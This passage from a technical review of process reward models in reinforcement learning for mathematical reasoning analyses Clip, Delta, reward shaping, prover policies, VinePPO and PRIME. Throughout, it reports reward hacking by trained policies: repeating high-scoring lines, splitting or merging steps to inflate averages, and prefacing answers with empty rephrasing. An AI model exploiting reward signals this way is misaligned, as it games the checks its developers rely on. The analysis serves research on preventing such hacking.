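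Length normalisation divides each score by the number of steps, so the total is the average score. The return can no longer grow without limit, but a policy can still raise the average by repeating its highest-scoring line. Take a correct solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, for an average of 0.84. Repeating the last line 16 more times raises the average to 0.93. Both versions pass the answer check, so the repetitive one gets the higher reward. In the researchers' tests, the version with the repeated last sentence scored higher under both the length penalty and length normalisation once it had enough repetitions.

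Averaging step scores also failed in actual training. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a PRM that marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One version of their reward was based 40% on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the verdict, and did not check the final answer. The policy began to split simple operations, such as basic additions, into many small steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Extra steps reduce the penalty for a wrong one. If the PRM marks one step wrong, the share of correct steps is 97% in the longer solution and 95% in the shorter one.

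Another version caused the opposite failure, in which the policy put its entire solution inside a single pair of step markers. This version gave each step a reward of plus or minus 1, divided by the number of steps, so a correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution. Rahman and colleagues report that the PRM still tried to divide the block into steps but usually marked the first part correct, and the policy continued to receive positive advantages.

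Developers can also penalise repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its reward model flags circular reasoning, and the policy loses 0.3 reward if it loops without reaching the exact answer. This targets repetition more closely than a length penalty does, but it depends on the reward model recognising every form of repetition.

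### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues instead changed the step rewards so that their sum has an upper limit. Write s for the PRM's score of step k. Clip subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a suitable threshold, most steps earn zero and only poorly rated steps lose reward, so adding a step can never raise the total. The researchers do not report their threshold.

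Delta takes differences between neighbouring scores:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step receives no step score because the answer check already judges it. When the rewards from step k onwards are added, every later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. Only the step's own score remains, so its return is

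$$s_k + 5c \quad \text{for } k < K, \qquad 5c \quad \text{for } k = K$$

To see the effect, compare a correct solution of four steps with a wrong one of 30 steps, where the PRM scores every step 0.9. The total rewards are:

| Reward | Correct, 4 steps | Wrong, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 5.0 | 0 |
| With raw step scores | 8.6 | 27.0 |
| With Clip, η = 0.8 | 5.0 | 0 |
| With Clip, η = 0.95 | 4.8 | −1.5 |
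| With Delta | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| With Clip and then Delta, η = 0.95 | 4.95 | −0.05 |

Raw scores give the wrong solution three times the reward of the correct one. Under Delta, 28 of the 30 step rewards are zero, the second-to-last is 0.9, and the last is zero by definition. With the lower threshold, Clip adds no reward for any step, because they all score above it. With the higher threshold, it subtracts 0.05 for each step, so the long solution loses more. Likewise, in the tests on padded solutions, Clip gave lower returns as the repetitions increased.

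*Cliff* (2026), a later method that learns process rewards from the first mistake in a solution, gives two conditions that together rule out gains from length alone. A correct solution must always rank above an incorrect one, and an incorrect solution must not gain by extending the part before its first error. In this example, raw scores violate both conditions. Delta always meets the first, because a correct solution earns at least 5 and an incorrect one at most 1. Clip can violate it, because its penalties can add up without limit, so a long correct solution with many low scores could rank below a short incorrect one. *Cliff* treats the second condition as optional, because a process reward should encourage extending a solution with real reasoning before the first error.

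Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, which is the opposite of rewarding a step for raising the score. If step 2 scores 0.5 and step 3 scores 0.9, Delta gives step 2 a reward of −0.4 although the solution is improving. This is harmless because training uses the return, which sums the rewards from a step onward, and the later step scores cancel in that sum. The return from step 2 therefore includes only its own score of 0.5 and the result of the answer check. In effect, Delta grades each step separately and adds the result of the answer check.

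Delta still leaves a small incentive to add steps. It credits every step except the last with its own score, so the tokens of an additional step can have a slightly higher return than the token that ends the solution. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because no clipped score is above zero. This may explain why the combination had the best greedy accuracy, although it beat Delta alone by only 0.76 points.

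Other researchers have since built similar limits into the reward model or the return. Zhang and colleagues reward each step with the logarithm of the estimated probability that it does not lead the solution into error. This reward is never above zero, so padding cannot raise the total, and their policy did not become repetitive. Another approach, min-form credit, replaces the sum of future rewards with the lowest of them.

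### Results on larger and stronger models

Gao and colleagues then trained six models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, including the one from the first experiment. Four were specialised in mathematics. The researchers trained each model with the answer check alone and with the answer check plus Clip and Delta. Greedy accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | MATH, start | MATH, answer check | MATH, with Clip and Delta | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, answer check | GSM8K, with Clip and Delta |
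|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.90 | 30.58 | 31.44 | 50.19 | 67.70 | 68.76 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | 69.98 | 70.26 | 70.94 | 83.62 | 84.61 | 85.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 76.00 | 76.34 | 76.78 | 85.14 | 86.73 | 87.34 |
| Qwen2-7B | 57.54 | 60.14 | 60.54 | 86.88 | 87.72 | 87.64 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 75.30 | 76.42 | 76.00 | 89.61 | 89.46 | 90.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.30 | 83.16 | 83.38 | 95.60 | 95.45 | 95.60 |

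(All six are the "Instruct" versions, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions.)

The paper's main results table compares the combined reward with the starting model, which makes the step scores look more useful than they were. Qwen2-1.5B gained 6.54 points on MATH, but the answer check alone accounted for 5.68 of them. Averaged over the six models, the answer check added 1.6 points on MATH, and the step scores added another 0.4. On GSM8K, the averages were 3.4 and 0.7 points. For the two smaller mathematics models, however, the step scores added more on MATH than the answer check did.

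For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.08 points, or four of the test set's 5,000 problems. Its developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, which may have left little room for improvement. Under sampling, its accuracy rose by 28.46 points, from 52.76% to 81.22%. Training with the answer check alone raised it by 27.19 points, so adding the process reward contributed only 1.27. Sampled accuracy started low because the model tended to produce strange characters, which both kinds of training largely corrected.

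The evidence for the step scores is more consistent when answers are sampled. On MATH, they raised sampled accuracy 0.4 to 1.8 points above the answer check's level for all six models. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 samples changed much less, by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. This suggests that the step scores mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

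Gao and colleagues say that Clip and Delta improved on the answer check for every model and measure except greedy decoding with Qwen2-Math-7B, but their detailed results contain other exceptions. With Qwen2-7B, the combined reward was slightly worse on GSM8K under greedy decoding and on MATH with 16 attempts, and two other comparisons were ties.

The gains from step scores are also small compared with the effect of batch size. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B using only the answer check and varied the number of questions and solutions per batch. Greedy accuracy on MATH ranged from 29.00% to 30.66%, a spread of 1.66 points, which is nearly twice the 0.86 points that Clip and Delta added. For Qwen2-7B, using four times as many questions per batch raised accuracy by 1.08 points, while the step scores raised it by 0.40. The main comparisons used the same batch size with and without step scores,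 so batch size does not explain those gains. But a developer with a fixed budget might have gained more from a larger batch than from training a PRM.

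## Why an accurate step score may add nothing to an outcome reward

Once Gao and colleagues had stopped their policies from padding solutions, the step scores added little to the answer check. An inaccurate PRM could explain the small gain, but basic reinforcement learning theory gives reason to expect little even from a perfect one. A PRM trained on automatic labels predicts the final result, which the answer check already supplies.

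### Progress adds up to the outcome

The value of a partial solution is the probability that the policy, continuing from there, reaches the right answer. A step's progress is how much it changes that value. For example, if the policy solves a problem half of the time, the value starts at 0.5. In a three-step solution that ends in a wrong answer, a good first step might raise the value to 0.75, a mistake in step 2 might lower it to 0.25, and the wrong answer in step 3 brings it to 0.

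| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after the step | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Progress | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Progress summed from this step to the end | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Outcome reward minus value before the step | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The last two rows match for every possible solution. Write v with subscript k for the value after step k, and c for the final result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the solution is complete, its value is simply c. In the sum of progress from step k to the last step K, the intermediate values cancel, as the scores do under Delta, which leaves

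$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\left(v_j - v_{j-1}\right) = c - v_{k-1}$$

The return from step k is therefore the outcome reward minus a baseline that does not depend on step k or anything after it. Subtracting such a baseline does not change the average update, so training a policy on its own exact progress gives the same average update as training it on the answer check. Adding progress to the answer check with weight α multiplies the average update by 1 + α, which a higher learning rate would also do.

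Exact progress scores can still reduce noise if training uses each step's own progress as its advantage and ignores later steps. In the example, under the outcome reward with a baseline of 0.5, the first step has an advantage of +0.5 in the three out of four rollouts that succeed and −0.5 in the fourth. The average is +0.25, which is the step's progress, but the standard deviation across rollouts is 0.43. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 therefore takes 75 rollouts, whereas an exact progress score gives it immediately. An accurate value network in PPO would bring the same benefit without a PRM.

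Raw values do not cancel in this way, which is why padding raised their sum in the earlier experiments. If the policy restates step 1 four times before making its mistake, the sum of the values rises from 1.0 to 4.0, while total progress stays at −0.5.

Delta also makes training close to training on the outcome reward alone, because the return from every step but the last is that step's score plus the reward of 5 for a right answer. If the score were exactly the policy's value at that point, the average return would be six times the value, compared with five times under the answer check alone. The update would be slightly larger but in nearly the same direction. Gao and colleagues' PRM learned from a larger model's completions, so its scores were not the policy's own values, but the calculation helps explain why Delta also added so little, even though it prevented padding.

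### Potential-based reward shaping

The cancelling sum is an instance of potential-based reward shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 for adding hints to a reward without changing which policies are best. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, describe the rule. The designer chooses a function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. Each move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

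$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a solution of T steps, the extra rewards sum to

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state is the problem itself, so the policy cannot affect its potential. The guarantee also requires that the policy gain nothing from the potential of the end state. In a task that never ends, this potential's contribution shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. A written solution ends, so the designer has to give every finished solution the same potential, such as zero. Progress instead uses the correctness of the answer as its final potential, which is also safe because it only adds weight to the outcome reward. Using a PRM's score for the last step is not safe, because the policy can earn extra reward by ending with text that the PRM overrates.

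For language models, the guarantee depends almost entirely on this end condition. A policy only appends text, so there is exactly one way to reach each partial solution. Without discounting, any set of step scores can then be written as changes in a potential, where the potential is the sum of the scores so far. Raw PRM scores therefore have the required form, but they fail the end condition because the final potential is the total score, which grows with length.

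Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an early failure with a bonus that was not potential-based. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle towards a goal and added an extra reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent rode in a loop to collect it repeatedly. Under potential-based shaping without discounting, the bonuses over a full loop add up to zero because the agent returns to the same potential.

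The guarantee covers only which policies are best, not how quickly training finds them, so a well-chosen potential can still speed up learning.

### Measuring progress with a different model

Setlur and colleagues accepted that progress measured with the policy being trained adds nothing to the average update. They proposed measuring it with a prover policy, a different model that completes the solution from the points just before and after each step.

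Measuring progress with a different model is not enough if training still sums progress to the end. Suppose a prover's values for the earlier solution are 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. The total progress is −0.8, which is again the final result minus a starting value. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that maximising total progress under any policy leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. It also gives a counterexample for raw values, in which the policy that maximises the sum of another policy's raw values falls at least a third of a point short of the best achievable reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

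Setlur and colleagues avoid the cancellation by crediting each step only with its own progress under the prover. The effective reward for taking step a from partial solution s is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where Q is the policy's chance of success after the step, A is the step's progress under the prover μ, and α is a weight. This changes the update, but it also gives up the shaping guarantee. Imagine that the policy succeeds 60% of the time after step X and 50% of the time after step Y, while the prover succeeds 20% of the time after X and 50% after Y. With α = 1, the update favours Y although X is better for the policy. The prover therefore has to agree broadly with the policy about which steps are good.

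The prover's chance of success must also be noticeably higher after some steps than after others. A very strong prover can reach the right answer from almost anywhere, even after a useless or mistaken step, so its progress scores are close to zero. The scores are also close to zero for a very weak prover, because it almost always fails. Setlur and colleagues recommend best-of-K provers as a starting point. These take K attempts from the policy and succeed if any of them is right, so a value of v under the policy becomes 1 − (1 − v)^K under the prover. The table gives the prover's progress for a good step on a hard problem, where the policy's value rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and on an easier one, where it rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

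| Attempts (K) | Hard problem | Easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.158 | 0.059 |
| 16 | 0.255 | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No single K suits both problems, and the best choice changes as the policy improves. A best-of-K prover also ranks next steps in the same order as the policy's own values, because the formula always rises with v. It only changes the size of the updates, making them larger where the policy rarely succeeds and smaller where it often does.

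Setlur and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound grows with the sum of distinguishability and alignment. Distinguishability is how much the prover's progress varies across the policy's possible next steps. Alignment is the average product of the prover's progress and the policy's own, which is negative when steps that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. A weak prover can therefore improve a stronger policy if it distinguishes the policy's steps well. The theorem assumes exact values, a separately adjustable probability for every step from every partial solution, and an idealised form of policy-gradient training.

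The proof in the preprint's appendix reverses a sign where it introduces the prover's scores, so the stated bound does not follow. A direct calculation from the same starting formula, for a small learning rate η, puts the improvement from each partial solution at approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A^{\pi}\left(A^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}\right)\right]$$

This expression includes alignment but not the variance of the prover's progress. Suppose that after one opening step the policy succeeds 1% of the time and the prover always succeeds, while after another opening step neither ever succeeds. Training on the prover's scores quickly makes the first opening more common, but initially each extra use of it adds only a 1% chance of success. The larger benefit comes later, once the policy has practised finishing from that opening. Distinguishability is therefore better understood as a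 reason to expect faster exploration over many updates than as a guarantee of improvement from each one.

### The hidden-sequence simulation

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial task. A policy wrote ten tokens from a 15-token vocabulary and received a reward of 1 only if they contained a hidden five-token sequence. The prover was a simple program that favoured the correct next token whenever the latest tokens matched the beginning of the hidden sequence. The higher its strength setting, the more heavily it favoured that token. The policy was a small neural network first trained to imitate samples from a program of this kind with strength 5.

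With a prover of strength 10, the policy reached 100% accuracy within 350 iterations. The researchers reported a tenfold gain in sample efficiency over the outcome reward. They also tested policies after only 100 iterations by taking the best of N samples. As N increased, performance improved five times faster for policies trained with the prover, because they had learned to write parts of the sequence.

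Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Outside this range, progress was close to zero in most states. The useful provers were somewhat stronger than the starting policy, but not strong enough to complete the sequence from every beginning.

Both arms used nearly exact values, estimated from more than 100 rollouts, so noise reduction cannot explain the difference. The researchers had built the hidden sequence into the prover, an advantage that would be hard to reproduce in mathematics. Its scores could reward a partly correct attempt even when the policy had almost no chance of finishing. The simulation shows that a well-matched prover can speed up learning greatly, but a poorly matched one adds almost nothing even when its scores are exact. With learned scores on language models, Setlur and colleagues reported a five- to sixfold gain in sample efficiency.

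### How much outcome rewards can teach

One might still expect outcome rewards to require far more data, since each solution supplies one number instead of one per step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* examines this for a fixed set of existing solutions, each with only a total reward. The method looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the step rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to the observed total. When the researchers use this function to predict how well a new policy would perform, the error is at most about

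$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step from a given state and how often the policy that produced the data did.

Doubling the number of steps requires about eight times as many solutions to keep the error constant. That is a substantial increase, but the number of solutions needed grows only as a power of the number of steps. The researchers conclude that, apart from such factors, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms.

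The result assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the existing solutions cover the steps the new policy will take. Coverage is hard to satisfy for language models because the state includes all the text so far, so C is a ratio of the probabilities of whole solutions under the new and old policies. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, the ratio is 1,024. Guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio, so the comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, but both bounds may be too loose to predict the results of real training runs.

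The theorem also concerns true step rewards that add up to the total reward. When the only goal is a right answer, the true reward can be zero at every step before the last. In that case, process supervision provides no more information than the outcome reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether labels for step validity would help.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that collects new data during training, as PPO and GRPO do. Under similar assumptions, their algorithm for outcome rewards needs at most roughly H times as many samples as a standard algorithm with step rewards. But they also constructed a family of two-step tasks in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially in d, the number of parameters in the reward, when the learner sees only the total reward, and with the square of d when it sees a reward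 for each step.

Step rewards help in those tasks because they contain information that the total leaves out. Researchers compute automatic step labels from the final answers of extra completions, so these labels add more outcomes but no new kind of information. Human judgements of whether a step is valid could add a new kind.

Outcome rewards in GRPO can also give different steps different credit. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, but solutions in a group often begin with the same text, and a shared step's credit is averaged over the solutions that contain it. Suppose that four of six solutions share a first step and three of those four are right, while the other two solutions are wrong. The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The shared step's average advantage is +0.5, which equals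 its estimated progress (the rise in success rate from 0.5 to 0.75) divided by the standard deviation.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that outcome-trained GRPO is equivalent to training with a step reward equal to the average outcome of all solutions in the group that share the text up to that point. Their proof assumes that all tokens in a group have equal weight and that each batch is used for only one update.

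To see how often solutions overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. Of 6,700 groups of six solutions to the same problem, 99.8% had shared openings that produced step-level differences in reward. With 36 solutions per group, all 1,100 groups did. These figures overstate how much step-level credit the policy received, because a group counted even if two solutions shared only one token that others lacked. After a solution diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens receive only the outcome reward. The overlap grew during training as the policy's solutions became more alike.

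The analysis also exposed a weakness in GRPO, which updates shared text in proportion to the number of solutions that contain it. If three solutions share an opening, and one earns the highest reward in the group while the other two fail, GRPO may make the opening less likely three times over. Sullivan and Koller divide each token's update by the number of solutions that share it. In tests on two small models, this beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, although many differences were within the margins of error. All four training runs with the change reached a higher peak accuracy on held-out problems than standard GRPO, on average in fewer than half as many steps. Developers may therefore be able to improve credit assignment by changing how GRPO uses outcome rewards, without training a PRM.

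### Learned scores in place of exact values

The cancellation and the prover argument both assume exact values, but a PRM only estimates them. An error in an intermediate score cancels out if training sums progress to the end, but it shifts credit between steps if each step receives only its own progress. In the earlier example, suppose the PRM rates the solution at 0.65 after the mistake in step 2, when its true value is 0.25. The progress of step 2 becomes −0.10 and that of step 3 becomes −0.65, so most of the penalty falls on the step after the mistake. Setlur and colleagues list such errors as a limitation of their method and suggest running the prover's completions during training instead of learning to predict their outcomes.

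Step values also change as the policy learns, so an outdated PRM is in effect a different prover. It may help or hurt, depending on how well its scores still distinguish the policy's steps and agree with the policy's own values for them.

Updating the scores during training does not automatically restore the shaping guarantee. One method learns its potential from outside advice while the agent trains, and its designers claimed that the method left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues found a flaw in the proof and showed in experiments that bad advice could lead the agent to a worse policy.

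When the shaping guarantee holds, it limits reward hacking. If the potential is fixed and has the same value at the end of every solution, a PRM's errors can slow learning but cannot give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one. This protection disappears when training adds up raw PRM scores, rewards the PRM's score for the last step, or credits each step separately.

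## Sample efficiency: process advantage verifiers, VinePPO and PRIME

Between October 2024 and February 2025, three research groups reported that step-level signals let language models learning mathematics match an outcome-only baseline with 2.5 to 9 times fewer updates, depending on the method and the model. The savings in computing time were smaller. Setlur and colleagues added learned progress scores to the reward. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, kept the reward unchanged and used fresh completions to work out which steps deserved credit. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which derives a reward for every token from a model that learns only from final answers.

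### Process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues trained a PRM to predict how often a prover policy would solve the problem from each point in a solution. They call it a process advantage verifier (PAV) because the difference between neighbouring predictions gives the prover's advantage, or progress, on that step. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step was the outcome reward plus that step's progress multiplied by a weight, α, as in their hidden-sequence simulation.

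The policies were Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them first on the MATH training set and then on the models' own correct solutions. For reinforcement learning they used REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a value network as the baseline.

The baseline's reward was almost certainly a check of the final answer against the known one, not a learned model's score, although they named the arm "ORM-RL" and the abstract reports gains "over ORMs". They define its objective as the average result of that check, and their appendix on the reinforcement learning runs mentions no learned ORM. This makes the comparison more useful than *Math-Shepherd*'s, which had only an ORM as its outcome reward.

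Training with the PAV raised the 2B model's test accuracy by 11 points and the 9B model's by 15. Both finished more than 7 points above the same models trained with the answer check alone, and they reached a given accuracy about six times faster. These differences are much larger than the one or two points in the earlier experiments.

The PAV also left the 2B policy with a wider range of solutions. Setlur and colleagues measured Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is right. The PAV policy led the answer-check policy by more than 7 points at every N up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the answer-check policy did worse than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning. The PAV policy also solved more of the problems that the fine-tuned model had failed in all 256 attempts. The researchers attribute this to the outcome reward penalising every step of a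 failed solution, whereas progress scores still reward its good steps, so the policy keeps trying promising openings.

They tried two provers, the fine-tuned 2B and 9B models. The 2B prover worked better for both policies, which fits their argument that a weak prover can improve a stronger policy. Both provers fell behind the policies within a few updates, yet the fixed PAVs continued to help.

It is less certain that the separate prover caused the whole gain. Learned progress scores reduce noise, as any good step-level estimate does, and a run that rewarded the policy's own progress would have shown how much of the gain this explains. The progress term also had a large weight, 5 for the 2B policy and 3 for the 9B policy, so it could outweigh the final result. The researchers chose these weights on a validation set, but most values between 0.5 and 6 beat the baseline, so the result does not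 depend on a lucky setting. Their appendix describes no similar search over the learning rate, which was very low (10⁻⁷) for both models. If the policy would have learned faster from the answer check alone at a higher rate, the sixfold figure is too high.

### The policy that rephrased the question

Setlur and colleagues also tested rewarding each step with the prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. In several training runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with the words "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example from the paper, it restates an algebra question and answers −2 instead of −12. In another, it still reaches the correct sum, 5n + 10.

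For example, suppose a strong prover solves a problem 90% of the time, both before and after the policy restates it. If each step is rewarded by the prover's chance of success after it, the restatement earns 0.9, and a useful step that raises the chance to 95% earns only 0.95. When the reward is progress, meaning the change in that chance, the restatement earns 0 and the useful step earns 0.05.

In theory the two rewards should lead to the same update, because they differ only by the prover's chance of success before the step, which is the same for every step the policy might take next. The researchers point out that this holds for an idealised update that compares all possible steps. Real training samples only a few, and a step with a positive reward tends to become more probable even if a better one exists. Once the policy starts nearly every solution by rephrasing the problem, it rarely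 tries anything else and cannot discover that solving the problem would get a higher reward. Unlike the padding in Gao and colleagues' experiments, this failure requires only one empty step per solution.

### VinePPO's fresh completions

VinePPO needs no learned scorer at all. A language model can resume from any partial text, so Kazemnejad and colleagues let the current policy finish each training solution several times from the start of every step. The share of correct completions is the estimated value at that point. With K completions, of which the k-th has result R_k, the estimated value and the advantage of a step from s to s′ are

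$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat A = \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)$$

Every token in the step receives this advantage. If three of nine completions sampled before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled after it succeed, the advantage is +0.33. The completions serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

*Math-Shepherd* used the same measurement for its labels, but here the reward is still the answer check, and the completions replace the value network that PPO would otherwise use to divide credit among the steps. There is no learned scorer whose errors the policy could exploit. The policy also gains nothing from padding, since restating a line doesn't change the average chance of success. Any improvement over PPO must therefore come from better credit assignment.

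The researchers trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, two open mathematics models, on MATH and GSM8K. They searched extensively for good PPO settings and then used the same settings for VinePPO, so any bias in tuning favoured PPO. They trained every method on 64 solutions per question. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder dataset.

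With VinePPO, RhoMath matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates and DeepSeekMath in 2.8 times fewer. The extra completions made each update take up to five times as long for RhoMath and twice as long for DeepSeekMath. On the same hardware, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 3.0 times faster in elapsed time for RhoMath and 1.51 times faster for DeepSeekMath. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then 9 improved RhoMath's accuracy on MATH and shortened the time to reach a given accuracy, because more accurate advantages made up for the slower updates.

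VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues consider this important because hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, and the policy learns little from problems it already solves.

They then examined why PPO lagged. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, they estimated the true value of each partial solution from 256 completions and compared it with the value network's prediction. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65%, against 70–90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text is less like its training data.

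Yet the value networks looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. A network can score well on that measure by predicting which problems are hard, even if it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one. This matters for the other experiments that used PPO, because a PRM that improves on the answer check may be making up for a poor value network, and better value estimates might achieve the same gain.

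Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case of their method in which the prover is the policy itself. Based on their hidden-sequence simulation, they expected smaller gains from VinePPO than from using a separate prover. But the simulation used nearly exact values in both arms, so it left out the noise reduction that VinePPO benefits from.

### Step scores from a model trained on outcomes

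PRIME builds on an earlier result by some of the same researchers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed that an ORM of a certain form already contains step scores. It consists of two copies of a language model, a reference that stays fixed and a second copy that changes in training. The score of a whole solution y is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

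where π_φ is the probability under the trained copy, π_ref the probability under the reference, and β a scaling constant. In the version that PRIME uses, training raises the score of solutions with right answers and lowers the score of those with wrong ones, so that it predicts the result.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. The score of the solution therefore splits into one reward per token:

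$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

A step's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their experiments, so a step scores +0.15 if it is 20 times as probable under the trained copy, and −0.15 if it is one-twentieth as probable.

These scores also have a meaning as progress. Let q_t be the running total after t tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that

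$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expression inside the expectation is the ratio π_φ(y)/π_ref(y). When this ratio is averaged over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution, the part for the unwritten text averages to 1, leaving only the ratio for the text so far. So q_t is an average of the scores of all possible endings, with extra weight on high scores. It approaches the plain average for large β, like a soft label, and the maximum for small β, like a hard label. A token's reward is the change in q_t, a kind of progress score.

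However, the identity holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It guarantees that the token rewards agree with the ORM's scores for complete solutions, but not that those scores are right. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that these rewards fit their training data as well as an ordinary PRM but often generalise poorly.

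In ranking tests on MATH, the implicit PRM did at least as well as *Math-Shepherd*, a PRM trained with step labels. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of the implicit PRM and a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same solutions, then used each to choose among candidates from three models. The best version, which learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions, averaged 50.4%, compared with 48.4% for the version that PRIME later adopted and 47.8% for *Math-Shepherd*. Collecting the data and training the model took 38.8 times as much computation for *Math-Shepherd* as for the PRIME version.

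Yuan and colleagues then trained their best version further on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels. This brought no improvement, with the average going from 50.4% to 50.1%. One would expect this result if automatic labels only add more information about outcomes, but they caution that the labels were noisy and that a better training procedure might have made use of them. The test also concerns ranking, so it does not show how the extra labels would affect a policy in training.

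### PRIME's online updates

An implicit PRM needs only right-or-wrong marks, which reinforcement learning with an answer check produces anyway. Cui and colleagues use this to keep the PRM up to date. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as the same fine-tuned model, so every token reward is zero at first. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong.
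2. The training code filters the problems according to how many solutions were right.
3. The PRM scores every token in the remaining solutions.
4. The PRM trains on the same solutions and marks.
5. The policy trains on the marks and the token scores together.

The PRM learns from the same kind of outcome rewards as the outcome baseline, without human labels, extra completions or a stronger model.

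The main comparison was with RLOO, an algorithm like GRPO that uses the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem as its baseline. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME's advantage combines the outcome reward and the sum of the remaining token rewards using this leave-one-out baseline, without dividing by the standard deviation. The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the training problems covered mathematics and programming.

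PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% of the updates, which is the source of the 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency that Cui and colleagues report. Their other headline figure, an improvement of 6.9%, also refers to the reward on training problems. The gains on test problems were smaller. After 240 updates, the average accuracies on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, in per cent, were:

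| Algorithm | Answer check alone | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

(Cui and colleagues print 36.9 for RLOO alone, but the seven scores beside it average 38.1. The gain is therefore 2.9 points, not 4.1.)

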